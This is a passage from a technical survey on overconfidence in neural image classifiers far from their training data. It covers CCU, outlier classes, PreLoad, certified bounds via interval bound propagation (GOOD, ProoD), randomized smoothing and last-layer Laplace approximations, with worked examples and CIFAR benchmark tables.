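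A corollary bounds the confidence over a whole ball. For all inputs within distance R of a point x₀, the training density is at most its value at x₀ if every training centre were R closer, and the outlier density is at least its value at x₀ if every outlier centre were R farther away. Putting these two bounds into r gives a certificate. In the example, the ball of radius 1 around x = 5 is the interval from 4 to 6. The certificate is 0.15, which is looser than the true maximum cap of 0.104 because it combines the training density at 4 with the outlier density at 6. The certificate holds no matter how sharply the logits spike inside the interval.

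CCU measures distance between images after rescaling the image space so that training images vary about equally in every direction. It limits how much it stretches directions in which they hardly vary. At prediction time, the method adds this rescaling and 200 distance computations to one pass through the classifier.

### A worst-case test around noise

To test the certificates, Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of uniform noise per dataset and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1/K. They then attacked CCU and several other methods inside these balls, taking 500 gradient steps from each of 50 random starts. An attack succeeded if it found a valid image on which the method's confidence exceeded its median confidence on familiar images.

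| | Plain | ACET | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifier** | | | | |
| Successful attacks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AUROC against attacked noise | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AUROC against plain noise | 96.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| AUROC against SVHN | 95.8% | 93.7% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Test error | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
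| **CIFAR-100 classifier** | | | | |
| Successful attacks | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0% |
| AUROC against SVHN | 78.8% | 73.9% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Test error | 23.3% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.9% |

Outlier exposure separates plain noise from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but fails completely when an attacker can search a ball around each noise image. An ensemble of five networks also fails completely, and dropout does little better. The test favours CCU because the attacker searches only balls in which CCU has a certificate. These balls are also large, but none of them contained a training or test image.

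CCU's perfect AUROC against attacked noise is an experimental result. On CIFAR-10, the certificates alone guarantee an AUROC of 94.7%, because CCU's confidence is also below 0.11 on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

ACET did nearly as well without any guarantee, but its success depended on how Meinke and Hein trained it. For the table, they started its inner search from web pictures. When they instead used uniform noise and the original limit of 0.3 per pixel, attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded 64.5% of the time. They attribute this to the small overlap between the certified balls, which are stretched in the rescaled image space, and the cubes that this version of ACET searched.

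CCU roughly matches outlier exposure on ordinary outliers, as expected, since both methods train the classifier to make uniform predictions on the same web pictures. CCU is somewhat worse at distinguishing handwritten letters from digits (92.0% against 95.8%) and better at detecting smoothed noise with a CIFAR-100 classifier (94.6% against 86.9%).

Gaussian mixtures over pixels are too crude to tell one kind of photograph from another, so the certificates are useful mainly for noise and for inputs far outside the image range. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* describes its models as the first with guaranteed low confidence on images from related tasks, such as letters given to a digit classifier. ProoD later kept CCU's method of mixing the classifier's prediction with the uniform distribution, but replaced the two Gaussian mixture densities with a trained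 discriminator that can be certified.

### Giving outliers a class of their own

A classifier can also have an extra class for all unfamiliar inputs. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) notes that object detectors commonly have such a background class. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues recommended one in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), after concluding that training for uniform predictions still leaves arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

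Adding an ordinary outlier class does not prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Its logit is affine in each linear region, like the others, so as an input is scaled up, the probability of the class whose logit grows fastest still approaches 1. If the "dog" logit grows fastest, at 0.5 per unit of scale, and the outlier logit grows at 0.4, the network will assign nearly all the probability to "dog" at large scales.

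Closer to the data, an extra class is nearly equivalent to outlier exposure. If the ideal probability of the outlier class at some input is q, we get the ideal prediction under outlier exposure by removing that class and adding q/K to each of the K others. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained models with both methods, using the same network, schedule and outliers. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, FPR@95 was 60.8% for plain training, 19.5% for outlier exposure and 19.3% for the extra class.

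The choice of score matters more than one can see from these averages. A classifier with an outlier class can flag an input when that class has a high probability, or when every original class has a low one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the outlier class's probability gave an FPR@95 of 2.4% on house numbers, against 7.5% for the largest original probability. On CIFAR-100 images, the outlier class's probability did worse, at 72.0% against 55.2%, while plain training gave 60.4%. The outlier class had learned to recognise its training outliers, which helped little with images that resemble those of the original classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend using the largest original probability when the outliers are unknown.

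The extra class had a much larger advantage in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which used photographs of diseased apple leaves. With 1,600 training outliers, the extra class reached an AUROC of at least 99.9% against cars, textures and flowers, none of which were among those outliers. Outlier exposure reached 82.6% to 93.3%, and the plain classifier 41.5% to 77.5%. Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but outlier exposure used the same 1,600 images. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra class, because the training also differed in other ways. The extra-class network learned from the outliers from the start and gave each class a separate yes-or-no output, whereas outlier exposure adjusted a finished softmax classifier at a low learning rate. Separate outputs alone, without outliers, raised AUROC to between 75.1%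 and 84.4%.

### PreLoad: an outlier logit that grows quadratically

Rashid and colleagues make sure that the outlier class wins far away by changing how its logit grows. Let g₁(x), g₂(x), … be the features, the activations that enter the last layer. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of features plus an offset. In their method, PreLoad, the outlier class has the logit

u₁g₁(x)² + u₂g₂(x)² + … + c, with every u_j positive

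PreLoad keeps the weights positive by learning their logarithms. Its training loss is the cross-entropy on labelled images plus the cross-entropy on outlier images, for which the outlier class is the correct answer.

Two theorems describe the limit:

- For any network, no original class's probability tends to 1 as an input is scaled towards infinity.
- For a ReLU network whose features have no two identical rows in their affine map, the outlier class wins in the limit for almost every input, and its probability tends to 1.

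The proof of the first theorem considers two cases. If an original logit grows without limit, some feature must too, and the squared features in the outlier logit then grow faster. If the original logit stays bounded above, its lead over the outlier logit is also bounded above, because the outlier logit never falls below c. Completing the square gives a bound that holds at every input. Leaving offsets aside, the lead of class k is at most the sum of w_kj²/(4u_j) over the features j, where the w_kj are the weights of class k. This keeps the confidence below 1 everywhere, but possibly by a tiny margin.

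The premise of the second theorem is stronger than it looks, because features usually come out of a ReLU, and any two that are off throughout a region have identical rows of zeros. The proof needs only that at least one feature keeps growing along the ray, but this can fail too. The GOOD classifier's features were all off in the outer regions examined, and with features like these, the outlier logit would stay at c and the offsets would determine which class wins. Layer normalization, which rescales activations to a fixed size, also stops the features from growing, although Rashid and colleagues point out that it keeps the ordinary logits bounded too.

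*PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a related theorem, with an even stricter premise, for a model of how single cells respond to interventions. The theorem requires the rows of the map that produces the features to be linearly independent, in which case the estimated density of the features falls to zero far from the data. A single feature that is off violates this premise.

Far from the training data, PreLoad's probabilities for the original classes all tend to zero, unlike CCU's, and its probability for the outlier class tends to 1. If a user discards the outlier class and rescales the others to sum to 1, the result is the ordinary softmax, which is still overconfident. To obtain a uniform limit, the user has to divide the outlier class's probability equally among the original classes.

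### When the outlier class takes over

Neither theorem gives the distance at which confidence falls. Suppose that along some ray an original class has the logit 3t and the outlier class has 0.1t², with all other classes far behind. The original class's lead grows to 22.5 at t = 15, where its probability is within one billionth of 1. The lead then shrinks, and the outlier class overtakes at t = 30. The original class's probability drops from 0.95 at t = 29 to 0.04 at t = 31. An ordinary image scaled up along such a ray reaches the top of the pixel range long before this point. CCU's certificates, in contrast, cover noise images within that range.

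The limit can matter much sooner when an input has no natural bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies predictions at future times and finds that its model reaches asymptotic behaviour within a few years of the last observations. It also extends the overconfidence theorem to cases where only some inputs, such as time, grow. The fixed inputs can be absorbed into the first layer's offsets, leaving a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are all scaled.

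### What PreLoad achieved, and what it costs

Rashid and colleagues made far-away test inputs by multiplying noise images by 10,000, or by moving 10,000 units from them in a random direction. They also tested on six ordinary OOD sets, two of which were noise. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over five training runs. "Free extra class" means an outlier class with an ordinary linear logit.

| | Plain | Outlier exposure | Free extra class | PreLoad |
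|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifier** | | | | |
| Scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions | 99.7% | 100% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Six ordinary OOD sets | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| **CIFAR-100 classifier** | | | | |
| Scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Six ordinary OOD sets | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 71.9% |

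With the free extra class, whether the outlier class wins far from the training data seems to depend on the random seed. In one case it let through 20.0% of far-away inputs, with an error bar of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give. Another result, 40.0%, fits two failures in five runs, and on house numbers the figure was 80%. PreLoad let through none of the far-away inputs on any of five datasets.

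The squared features make little difference on ordinary outliers, where PreLoad and the free extra class perform about equally well. Their advantage over outlier exposure comes partly from using the probability of the outlier class as the score. Near-OOD inputs remain hard to detect. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR@95 was 80.5% for PreLoad and 79.2% for plain training.

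PreLoad also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 5.4 points. Adding it to an already trained classifier reduced the drop to half a point, but the average FPR@95 on the six ordinary sets was then 39.5%. This version used ten epochs to fit the new class's weights and ten more to train the whole network.

Both CCU and PreLoad need a suitable collection of outliers, which is the main practical difficulty of outlier exposure. CCU used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. PreLoad used a replacement set of 300,000 images. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* says that when a classifier has a thousand or more classes, it is very hard to find pictures that contain none of them. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection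 requires. The quality of the outliers affects performance on realistic images but not the guarantees about the limit.

### A noise class without a growth constraint

In low-dimensional problems, noise can cover the whole space of interest, so a freely learned class may be enough. In *ContraMap*, Le and Zhi (2026) apply this to the maps a robot builds of its surroundings. The input is a position in two or three dimensions, and the classes are "free" and "occupied", or types of object. Le and Zhi scatter random points over the scene, label them "uncertain", and train an ordinary softmax classifier with this extra class.

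Le and Zhi justify ContraMap with the same mixture formula. If the noise is spread evenly and the density of observations falls with distance from the data, the ideal probability of "uncertain" rises with that distance. On a map of an Intel building, ContraMap trained in 2.5 seconds, compared with 288 seconds for a Bayesian method. Its AUROC for telling occupied from free space was slightly lower (96.3% against 96.9%). Le and Zhi judged the uncertainty estimates by inspecting the maps.

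The argument applies only where there is noise. ContraMap's features are Gaussian bumps around fixed reference points, and they all fade to zero far outside the scene. Le and Zhi write the model without offsets, so every logit also tends to zero there. In a map with the classes "free", "occupied" and "uncertain", the probability of each class then approaches 1/3. The bounded features prevent overconfidence in this region, but nothing makes "uncertain" the most probable class.

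Inside the scene, the result depends on how much noise is added and where. For the occupancy maps, Le and Zhi used as many noise points as observations. On tabletop scenes with up to ten objects, that much noise degraded the map, so they cut it to 2.5% of the data and concentrated it near the objects, although their argument assumes that the noise is spread evenly.

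## Certified limits on confidence around outlier images

CCU's certificates are useful mainly for noise, and outlier exposure provides no certificates. A classifier with low confidence on an unfamiliar photograph can still have high confidence on slightly altered copies, because the gap between its logits can be zero at the photograph and rise steeply around it.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an outlier equal logits, and the gap between them changes at a rate of 0.2 per unit in each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. An attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the gap. The gap grows by 0.01 × 0.2 × 3,072 = 6.1, and confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.998. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the gap by about 0.1, so adding random noise to the outlier would not reveal the problem.

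In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, which introduced GOOD, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein give the example of a chimpanzee photograph. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the photograph, but became overconfident after changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. For GOOD, they proved that no such change could raise the confidence above 22.7%.

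If an attack fails, either no altered copy of the image within the allowed distance makes the network confident, or the search got stuck. The risk of getting stuck is greater around outliers, because training for uniform predictions can make the network's output completely flat there, leaving no gradient to follow. A certificate gives an upper bound on the network's confidence for every image within the stated distance, so it does not depend on a search.

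### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a bound by working out the range of values that each unit can take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. It represents each range by a centre and a radius:

1. *Input.* The centres are the outlier's pixel values, and every radius is ε.
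2. *Linear layer.* Pass the centres through the layer like an ordinary input. For the radius of each output, multiply every input radius by the absolute value of its weight and add up the products.
3. *ReLU.* Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range. The ReLU never decreases, so this gives the ends of the new range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, which has no ReLU.

Take an image with two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and let ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons and two classes:

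h₁ = ReLU(2a − b), h₂ = ReLU(a − b − 0.2), logit gap = 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1.4

For the image itself, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the gap is 0, so the confidence is 0.5. IBP then gives these ranges:

- Before its ReLU, the first neuron has centre 0.7 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. Its range is 0.4 to 1.0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.
- The second neuron has centre 0 and radius 0.2. The ReLU cuts its range from between −0.2 and 0.2 to between 0 and 0.2.
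- The gap is at most 2 × 1.0 − 4 × 0 − 1.4 = 0.6, and at least 2 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.4.

The first class's probability is therefore at most 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) = 0.65, and the second's is at most 1 / (1 + e^−1.4) = 0.80. The certificate is the larger bound, 0.80.

The true range of the gap is −0.6 to 0.2, so the confidence never exceeds 0.65. IBP overestimates the confidence because it treats the neurons as independent. No single image can bring the first neuron to 0.4 and the second to 0.2, because the first value requires both pixels to be 0.4, while the second requires a to be 0.6 and b to be 0.2.

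These overestimates compound from layer to layer. If a unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the radius of its range is ten times that of each input, even though the effects of most small changes would largely cancel. After several such layers, the ranges are too wide to be useful. Researchers counteract this by including the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. *Position* (2025), which discusses what certificates contribute to security, notes that the bounds remain conservative and that until recently they worked for only a few types of architecture.

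### GOOD: from logit differences to confidence

GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits. Let D_kl be the IBP upper bound on f_k − f_l over all images within ε of the outlier, with D_kk = 0. Since p_k = 1 / Σ_l exp(−(f_k − f_l)), the confidence of these images is at most

max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

With ten classes, the confidence bound is 0.23 if every D between different classes is 1, and 0.94 if every one is 5. GOOD subtracts one class's last-layer weights from the other's before computing the final range, so anything the two logits share cancels. Bounding the logits separately would give a looser bound.

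During training, GOOD adds the penalty log(1 + D²/2) for each outlier, where D is the largest of the D_kl. The logarithm is necessary because D can initially be so large that it would outweigh the classification loss. Even then, applying the penalty at full strength from the start makes the network give uniform predictions on all inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein therefore increased ε and the weight of the penalty gradually over the first 200 to 300 of 900 epochs.

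Some pictures in the outlier collection belong to the training classes, and certifying low confidence around them also lowers confidence on those classes. A variant, GOOD₈₀, sorts the outliers in each batch by their penalty and applies the certified version only to the lowest 80%. For the rest, it penalises only the logit differences at the image itself.

### Guaranteed and adversarial AUROC

To measure worst-case detection, replace each outlier with the most confident image within ε of it and leave the familiar images unchanged. Nobody can compute the resulting AUROC exactly for a large network, but two other quantities bracket it:

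- *Adversarial AUROC* uses the most confident image that an attack finds. The attack may miss a worse one, so this figure can be too high.
- *Guaranteed AUROC* uses the certified upper bound on confidence. The bound may be loose, so this figure can be too low.

A method without certificates has a guaranteed AUROC of 0% by convention, because its confidence could be 1 for all anyone has proved.

GOOD's guarantees are strongest when the outliers look very different from the training images. A house-number classifier trained with the certified penalty on all outliers (GOOD₁₀₀) had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 at a radius of ε = 0.03. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for plain training. A digit classifier trained the same way had an average confidence of 27.1% on handwritten letters, which were not in its training data, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure. But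 its guaranteed AUROC against letters was only 3.3% at ε = 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ and plain training of the same network both reached 90.1% accuracy, so the certified penalty itself had almost no effect on accuracy. The method loses accuracy because IBP needs a fairly shallow network, whereas a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 95%. It also scales poorly to more classes. When Meinke and colleagues used GOOD's code and settings to train CIFAR-100 classifiers, accuracy stayed below 25%.

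### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD avoids the loss of accuracy by certifying a separate, small network. This network, the discriminator, has a single output g(x), which gives the probability that an input is in-distribution:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

An ordinary classifier of any architecture supplies the softmax probabilities s_k. ProoD mixes them with the uniform prediction, as CCU does:

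p_k(x) = q(x) s_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Since s_k is at most 1, the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K, which increases with q. If q̄ is an upper bound on q over all images within ε of an outlier, the confidence of those images is at most

1/K + q̄ (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and q̄ = 0.2, the certificate is 0.28, even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 1.

The training has three stages:

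1. Train the discriminator on labelled images and outliers. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−g(x))) for a labelled image x, and log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) for an outlier z, where ḡ(z) is the IBP upper bound on g within ε of z. This needs one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.
2. Add a constant Δ to g. The first stage treats familiar images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes q low. Adding Δ = 3 amounts to assuming that familiar images are 20 times as common.
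3. Freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the mixed prediction p.

Step 2 improves ordinary performance but weakens the certified guarantee. If ḡ is −1 for some outlier, the certified limit on confidence is 0.34 with ten classes, but a shift of 3 raises that limit to 0.89. Meinke and colleagues tried shifts from 0 to 6. Among the shifts that beat outlier exposure on unaltered outliers of the type used in training, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. If none beat it, they chose the shift with the highest ordinary AUROC.

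The discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 MB, less than a third of the classifier's memory. Training it on CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card, and training the classifier took another four. Guaranteed AUROC showed no relation to size across ten larger and smaller discriminators.

### Why negative weights give a uniform limit

ProoD also forces every weight w_j in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, by writing it as −exp(v_j) and learning v_j. The discriminator's output is then

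g(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

where the h_j are the discriminator's features. They come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative.

As an input is scaled up by a factor α, it eventually stays in a single linear region of the discriminator, where each feature has the form αu_j + d_j. No u_j can be negative, because the feature would eventually fall below zero, which the ReLU prevents. If at least one u_j is positive, the negative weight on that feature makes g fall without limit. Then q tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/K, regardless of the classifier's output. Without the constraint that the weights be negative, g could instead rise without limit.

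The proof fails if every u_j is zero, for instance because all the features are off. Meinke and colleagues made 100 attempts to find a direction in which q stays high, each with 40,000 gradient steps, but q decayed to zero every time. Even if such a direction exists, confidence cannot tend to 1 along it, because the features can only lower g. This means g never exceeds b, and confidence never exceeds 1/K + (K − 1)/K × 1/(1 + e^−b). However, this cap can be very weak. With ten classes, it would be 0.998 if b were 6 after the shift.

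### What the certificates guarantee on CIFAR

Meinke and colleagues trained the following CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from OpenImages, a large photo collection. The attacks and certificates cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. ATOM is a 2021 method that combines adversarial training with a search for informative outliers.

| | Outlier exposure | ACET | ATOM | GOOD₈₀ | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
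| Accuracy | 94.91% | 93.43% | 93.63% | 87.39% | 94.99% |
| **AUROC against SVHN** | | | | | |
| Unaltered | 97.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.0% | 4.6% | 24.1% | 76.8% | 54.1% |
| Guaranteed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| **AUROC against CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Unaltered | 91.1% | 86.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.9% | 4.0% | 21.7% | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Guaranteed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.1% | 46.1% |

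ProoD matches outlier exposure on unaltered images and adds a modest guarantee. For comparison, a detector that gave every image the same score would get 50% under any attack if ties counted as half, though it would be useless on ordinary outliers. GOOD₈₀ resists the attacks better than ProoD, but it is less accurate and its bounds are looser. ProoD's guaranteed and adversarial figures differ by less than a point here, so a tighter method than IBP would hardly improve its guarantees.

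The guarantees are much weaker for a CIFAR-100 classifier. ProoD has an accuracy of 77.16% and an AUROC of 91.5% against SVHN, but its guaranteed AUROC is only 19.7%. The discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUROC of 58.2%. However, the discriminator separates even unaltered images poorly, and preserving the classifier's performance required a shift of Δ = 5, which leaves the discriminator little influence. Larger images do not necessarily make certification harder. On ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal, ProoD reached an accuracy of 97.25% and guaranteed AUROCs of 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft.

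### ACET and ATOM were less robust than reported

The paper that introduced ATOM reported near-perfect adversarial AUROCs for both ATOM and ACET under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.03). Meinke and colleagues attacked the released models again, allowing changes of only 0.01. With SVHN images as the outliers, the adversarial AUROC was 8.6% for the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM, 0.2% for the CIFAR-100 version, and 0.0% for the CIFAR-100 version of ACET. Only the CIFAR-10 version of ACET kept a high AUROC, at 87.6%.

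The new attacks were better at escaping flat regions. They started from several random points and from a lower-contrast copy of each image, and they included a search that needs no gradients. Retraining ACET and ATOM gave inconsistent results, and some runs had almost no robustness. The adversarial AUROC of an uncertified method therefore depends heavily on the strength of the attack. The adversarial AUROCs for GOOD and ProoD may also be too high, but stronger attacks cannot push them below the guaranteed values.

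### Outliers, radius and false positives

GOOD and ProoD both need a suitable collection of outliers for training. Their certificates carry over to kinds of outlier not seen in training, but each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image. The radius of 0.01 is small, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image. When the radius increases from 0.01 to 8/255, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 falls from 46.1% to 39.2%.

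A greater problem for anyone choosing a threshold is that there is no useful bound on FPR@95. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, ProoD accepts 9.1% of unaltered house numbers, but the guaranteed figure is 100%. Attacks also reach 100%, so tighter bounds would not help. AUROC measures how often a familiar image gets higher confidence than an altered outlier, and many familiar images have very high confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, however, must also accept some with low confidence, and an altered outlier only has to match those. GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed FPR@95 is also 100%, although the attacks reached only 48.8%.

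### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for any architecture. It replaces a classifier's prediction at x with the average prediction over many copies of x with added Gaussian noise. This average changes gradually with x because the noisy copies of two nearby images have largely overlapping distributions. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this to prove a lower bound on the expected confidence in a predicted class, whereas limiting confidence around an outlier requires an upper bound.

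*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit for a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed confidence can change by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, per unit of Euclidean distance. With the paper's σ of 0.12, this is 6.6 per unit. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55, which gives a bound far above 1, the largest change possible. The certificate is useful only for much smaller changes. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, requires 10,000 noisy copies per image, and holds with high probability rather than certainty.

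Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for their method, DISTRO, but this is essentially an ordinary AUROC for the smoothed classifier, not a worst-case figure like those for GOOD and ProoD. They give a score of 0 to every image whose smoothed confidence is at most one half. For the rest, the score is a bound that increases with the smoothed confidence and holds within a radius that differs between images and can be close to zero. Because they apply the same formula to familiar images and outliers, the scores rank images in the same order as smoothed confidence does, apart from ties at 0.

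DISTRO is ProoD with a diffusion model that removes noise from the image before classification. The IBP certificate is nearly unchanged, with an average guaranteed AUROC of 59.5% at a radius of 0.01, but the adversarial AUROC rises from 64.2% to 83.2%. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may not be real, because the denoiser adds randomness that makes standard attacks less effective.

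Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) train a detector whose scores for any two images differ by no more than the Euclidean distance between them. This bound directly provides the certificate, and the method generates its own outliers. It works for digits, with an average AUROC of 95.5% for telling one digit from the rest and a certified AUROC of 89.9% at a distance of 16/255. For CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was only 57.4% even without an attack.

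### Recent detectors without certificates

Work on OOD detection in 2025 and 2026 still tests robustness with attacks. *HALO* (2025) adapts a standard form of adversarial training and reports better results than earlier methods under several kinds of attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method for networks that are already trained. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and raises high scores further if they are stable across the copies.

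For a CIFAR-10 classifier, attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel reduced the average AUROC to 3.8% with ordinary confidence and 52.7% with ROSS. At 2/255, slightly less than the radius of ProoD's certificates, ordinary confidence reached 57.8% and ROSS 77.7%. More noise made ROSS more robust but worse at detecting unaltered outliers. ROSS has no certificate, so a stronger attack could still lower its AUROC.

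## Putting a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights

Training ends with a single setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the data about as well. These settings largely agree on inputs like the training images but can disagree on any others. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all plausible settings, weighting each by its probability given the data, so disagreement between them makes the averaged prediction less confident. If half of the settings give "dog" a probability of 1 and the other half give "cat" a probability of 1, the average is 0.5 for each class.

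Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. An approximation that takes little computation keeps the hidden layers fixed and puts a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that, for two classes, this is enough to keep confidence from tending to 1. The method works on a trained network without retraining it.

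### The Laplace approximation

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, ‖w‖²/(2σ₀²). In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on each weight, with mean 0 and variance σ₀². The sum of the two terms is the negative logarithm of the weights' probability given the data, up to a constant.

At the trained weights w\*, the slope of this loss is zero, so the loss nearby is roughly a quadratic bowl:

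loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ Λ (w − w\*)

Λ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the bowl. A probability distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean w\* and covariance Σ = Λ⁻¹. This Gaussian is called the Laplace approximation. Its variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where the loss is flat. The idea dates from the 18th century, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) credits David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks in 1992.

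For a two-class network whose last layer computes the logit wᵀφ from the features φ, the curvature is

Λ = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ + I/σ₀²

where the sum runs over the training examples, pₙ is the predicted probability for example n, and I is the identity matrix. An example with pₙ = 0.5 counts about 250 times as much as one with pₙ = 0.999. In a feature direction that no training example uses, the sum contributes nothing, and the variance stays at σ₀².

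The whole procedure runs after training:

1. Choose a prior variance σ₀².
2. Pass the training data through the network once and add up the curvature of the last layer.
3. Add 1/σ₀² to the diagonal and invert the matrix.
4. For a new input, compute the features φ. The logit then has a Gaussian distribution with mean m = w\*ᵀφ and variance v = φᵀΣφ.
5. Average the class probabilities over that distribution.

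With two classes and 2,048 features, step 3 inverts one matrix with 2,048 rows. With 1,000 classes, the last layer has about two million weights, and their full covariance matrix would have about four trillion entries. A Kronecker factorization avoids forming this matrix by building the covariance from one small matrix for the classes and another for the features.

### The probit formula

With two classes, a short formula approximates the average in step 5. Its derivation replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian:

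1. The curve Φ(ca) with c = √(π/8) closely follows the logistic function of a logit a. Both have a slope of 1/4 at zero.
2. Φ(ca) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z falls below ca. Averaging over a therefore gives the probability that ca − Z is positive. This difference is Gaussian with mean cm and variance 1 + c²v, so the probability is Φ(cm/√(1 + c²v)).
3. Applying the approximation in reverse gives

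p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

The formula is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, √(1 + πv/8), for each input. Far from the data, this temperature grows along with the logits. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

### Why confidence levels off

As an input x is scaled up by α, it eventually stays in one linear region, where the features have the form αu + d. The mean of the logit is then αw\*ᵀu plus a constant, and for large α its standard deviation is close to α√(uᵀΣu). Both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio settles down, and the logit in the probit formula tends to

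w\*ᵀu / √(π uᵀΣu / 8)

Suppose the logit's mean grows by 3 per unit of scale and its standard deviation by 2. At scale 1, the plain network's confidence is 0.95 and the averaged confidence is 0.87. At scale 10, the plain network's confidence is within 10⁻¹² of 1, while the averaged confidence is 0.916, which equals its limit to three decimals.

Each network drawn from the Gaussian is still asymptotically overconfident. Far from the training data, it gives a probability of nearly 1 to one of the two classes, depending on the sign of its slope. The exact average probability of the class that most networks predict therefore tends to the share of networks that predict it. This share is below 1 because some networks predict the other class. In the example it is Φ(3/2) = 0.933, slightly above the probit value.

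A limit of 0.92 is below 1 but still high. Lowering it to 0.6 would require the standard deviation to grow by about 12 per unit of scale instead of 2. Confidence can also rise with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues show that if the hidden layers have no offsets, confidence in the outermost region rises towards its limit, as it does in the example.

Their theorem shows that the limiting logit in any direction is at most ‖w\*‖ / √(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction that the data constrain most. The bound can be too loose to be useful. If ‖w\*‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, it allows a confidence within 10⁻³⁴ of 1. More training data usually loosens the bound, because every example adds curvature and so narrows the Gaussian.

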